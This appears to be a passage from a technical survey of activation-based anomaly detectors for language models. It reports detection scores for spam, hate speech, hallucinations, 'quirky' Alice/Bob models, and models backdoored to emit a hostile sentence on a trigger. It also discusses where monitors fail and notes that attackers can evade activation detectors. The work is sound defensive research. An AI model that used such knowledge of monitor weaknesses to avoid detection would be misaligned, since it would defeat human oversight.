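To score a whole text, a detector has to combine the activations of the text's tokens. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the token activations in the second-to-last layer of a model that screens prompts. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar if this average is far from both the "safe" and the "unsafe" training prompts. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging can hide the difference between normal and unusual texts. For example, a text whose tokens alternate between +1 and −1 along some direction has the same average as one whose tokens are all at 0.

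The length of a text can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested a distance-based score on spam messages using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The score's AUROC was 0.919 on all messages but only 0.530 when the spam and normal messages were of similar length.

His main detector reduces each text to nine numbers that describe how its activations change through the layers, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from normal texts. On hate speech, with lengths matched, it scored 0.444, so it rated hateful texts as more normal than the normal texts more often than not. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they did contain some useful information. On ironic tweets, the detector scored 0.435 and the classifier 0.614, and nearest-neighbour distance also tended to rate the ironic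 tweets as more normal.

Saghir explains the reversal by splitting the average squared distance of a group into two parts:

$$\text{average } D^2 = \text{squared distance of the group's centre} + \text{spread around that centre}$$

The centre of the hateful texts was further from the reference, but the texts were less spread out, and this outweighed the difference between the centres. In high dimensions, a tiny difference in spread is enough to do this. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the shift adds 25, but if the unusual activations were also 0.3% less spread out in every direction, their average distance would be the same as that of normal ones.

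The problem isn't universal, since the same detector scored about 0.85 on both spam and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards in the development data. Correcting the spread also doesn't always help. When Saghir rescaled the unusual groups to match the normal spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545 for hate speech but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for held-out spam.

### Hallucinations

Some researchers use the same distances to look for *hallucinations*, confident but false statements by a language model. This is difficult because a question can be ordinary even if the model doesn't know the answer, and an unusual question can have an easy answer. For example, asking for an obscure chemist's date of birth may produce much the same activations as asking for a famous one's.

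Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, found that distances between text embeddings have a different distribution for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. A detector based on this difference was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if half the answers were hallucinated.

Other methods combine distance from normal activations with the model's own uncertainty, or use a different measure instead. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures how far an activation is from the boundary where a different next token would become the most likely one. This distance equals the gap between the two tokens' scores divided by the distance between their weight vectors. A long distance is a good sign here, because a small change to the activation could not change the prediction. The measure needs no assumption about the shape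 of normal activations.

### Quirky models

Mechanistic anomalies are hard to study because nobody knows why a real model gives the answers it does. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by training models to answer correctly if the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it names Bob. The detector learns only from easy questions that name Alice, then has to distinguish hard questions that name Bob from hard questions that name Alice. According to EleutherAI, Mahalanobis distance, applied to the outputs of probes at every layer, had an average AUROC of 0.95.

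But a detector could achieve this by noticing the name "Bob" without detecting any difference in reasoning. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character and tested on names that the detector had not seen. The average for Mahalanobis distance on activations was 0.816 in Mistral 7B and 0.741 in Llama 3.1 8B. The results varied greatly between tasks, as these averages over many detectors show:

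| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for the two characters on both population and sentiment, so there was an anomaly to detect in the cases where detection failed.

The choice of shape mattered little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a method based on local neighbourhoods. Its correlation with a count of newly active sparse autoencoder features was 0.99. A better predictor of success was how far apart the two modes were:

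$$S = \frac{|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}|^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The five-standard-deviation shift in 4,096 dimensions has an S of about 0.006, which is in the range where no detector did well. These results give little reason to think that curved surfaces determine whether detection works.

Detectors improve when they can also use a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The best such method averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. Such methods are useful for reviewing past behaviour, but they can't catch an anomaly the first time it happens. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, methods that measure how much each internal component affects the answer did not consistently outperform those that use only activations.

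### Models with hidden triggers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested detectors on models trained to respond to a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. The trigger was a tag in the prompt in one version and a biography that implied the user was a software engineer in another. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | Loss correlation |
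|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's job, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The autoencoder method scores an activation by its reconstruction error. Of these methods, it comes closest to measuring distance from a curved surface, but it did no better than guessing on the biographies.

The loss correlation is Keenan and colleagues' own method and does not use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how they affect the loss on the new input and on trusted inputs. If the model handles both the same way, the losses should rise and fall together. Keenan and colleagues note that attackers can evade detectors that use internal activations.

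These tests are easier than ARC's vault problem. The triggered response is always the same sentence, so a simple search of the output would also detect it, and the loss correlation may partly reflect that strange output. The distance could also be responding to the tag itself. Running the same prompts through the model before its trigger training would show how much of the score comes from the tag. Some of the score must come from training, because the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance in Gemma rose from 0.779 to 0.943 as training continued.

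### Do these detectors answer the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that being far from normal activations is not the same as coming from a different distribution. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. When they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its activations for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance identified the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

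Even when the activations contain the relevant information, a detector has to find it among many irrelevant directions. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, choosing the best number of principal components for each kind of unusual image raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But this choice required examples of the unusual images, and the best directions for one kind made detection of other kinds worse. Choosing directions without such examples can also make detection worse. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, keeping only the leading principal components lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796.

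A more accurate model of normal activations does not necessarily detect unusual inputs better either. Suppose normal values have mean 0 and unusual ones mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal values scores by distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the normal mean far below 0 ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.92, the best possible. The best score is the ratio p(h | unusual)/p(h | normal), and normal data can only be used to estimate the denominator. Li and colleagues found the same effect in a real classifier, where detection improved steadily as they replaced the fitted covariances with spherical ones.

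Their estimate of the irreducible error is less convincing. They train a linear classifier on both normal and unusual activations and treat its errors as irreducible for any method that uses those activations. But no linear classifier can separate the centre of a circle from the points on the circle, while nearest-neighbour distance does so perfectly. Some of the "irreducible" error could therefore come from the classifier's boundary being flat.

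The criticism also applies less to detecting mechanistic anomalies, which are cases of unusual processing. If a classifier processes a dog exactly as it would a cat, a monitor for unusual processing should not flag it. But distance is an imperfect measure of how much the processing differs, because two ways of reaching an answer may differ only slightly in their activations, while a harmless change of topic can move the activations a long way.

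Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues found that even the largest vision model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, had over 5% of this linear error on a difficult set of unfamiliar images.

### Layers, scaling and false alarms

The best layer varies between tasks. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often worked better than the last one, and they combined layers using learned weights. In Johnston and colleagues' addition task, the Mahalanobis distance detector for Llama scored 0.925 on average across layers and 1.000 in the best layer. A researcher who picks the best layer after seeing the answers will overestimate how well the detector works. If 20 layers all performed at chance, with independent random errors of 0.05 in their scores, the best would still score about 0.59.

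Rescaling individual coordinates can change an activation's nearest neighbours, but not its Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance changes to match. In the earlier example of one coordinate with variance 10,000, that coordinate contributes about 70% of the squared Euclidean distance between two activations. Scaling every activation to the same length affects both methods. A version of Mahalanobis distance that does this did slightly better for both kinds of trigger in Keenan and colleagues' tests, with gains from 0.001 to 0.055. However, it would miss an input whose activation was unusual only in length.

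A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, its scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, and 100 of a million inputs are anomalous. A threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs catches about 50 anomalies and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation monitor that takes little compute, with a low threshold, to select inputs for a slower, more accurate check. Flagging 10% of normal inputs would catch about 85 anomalies and send about 100,000 inputs to the second check.
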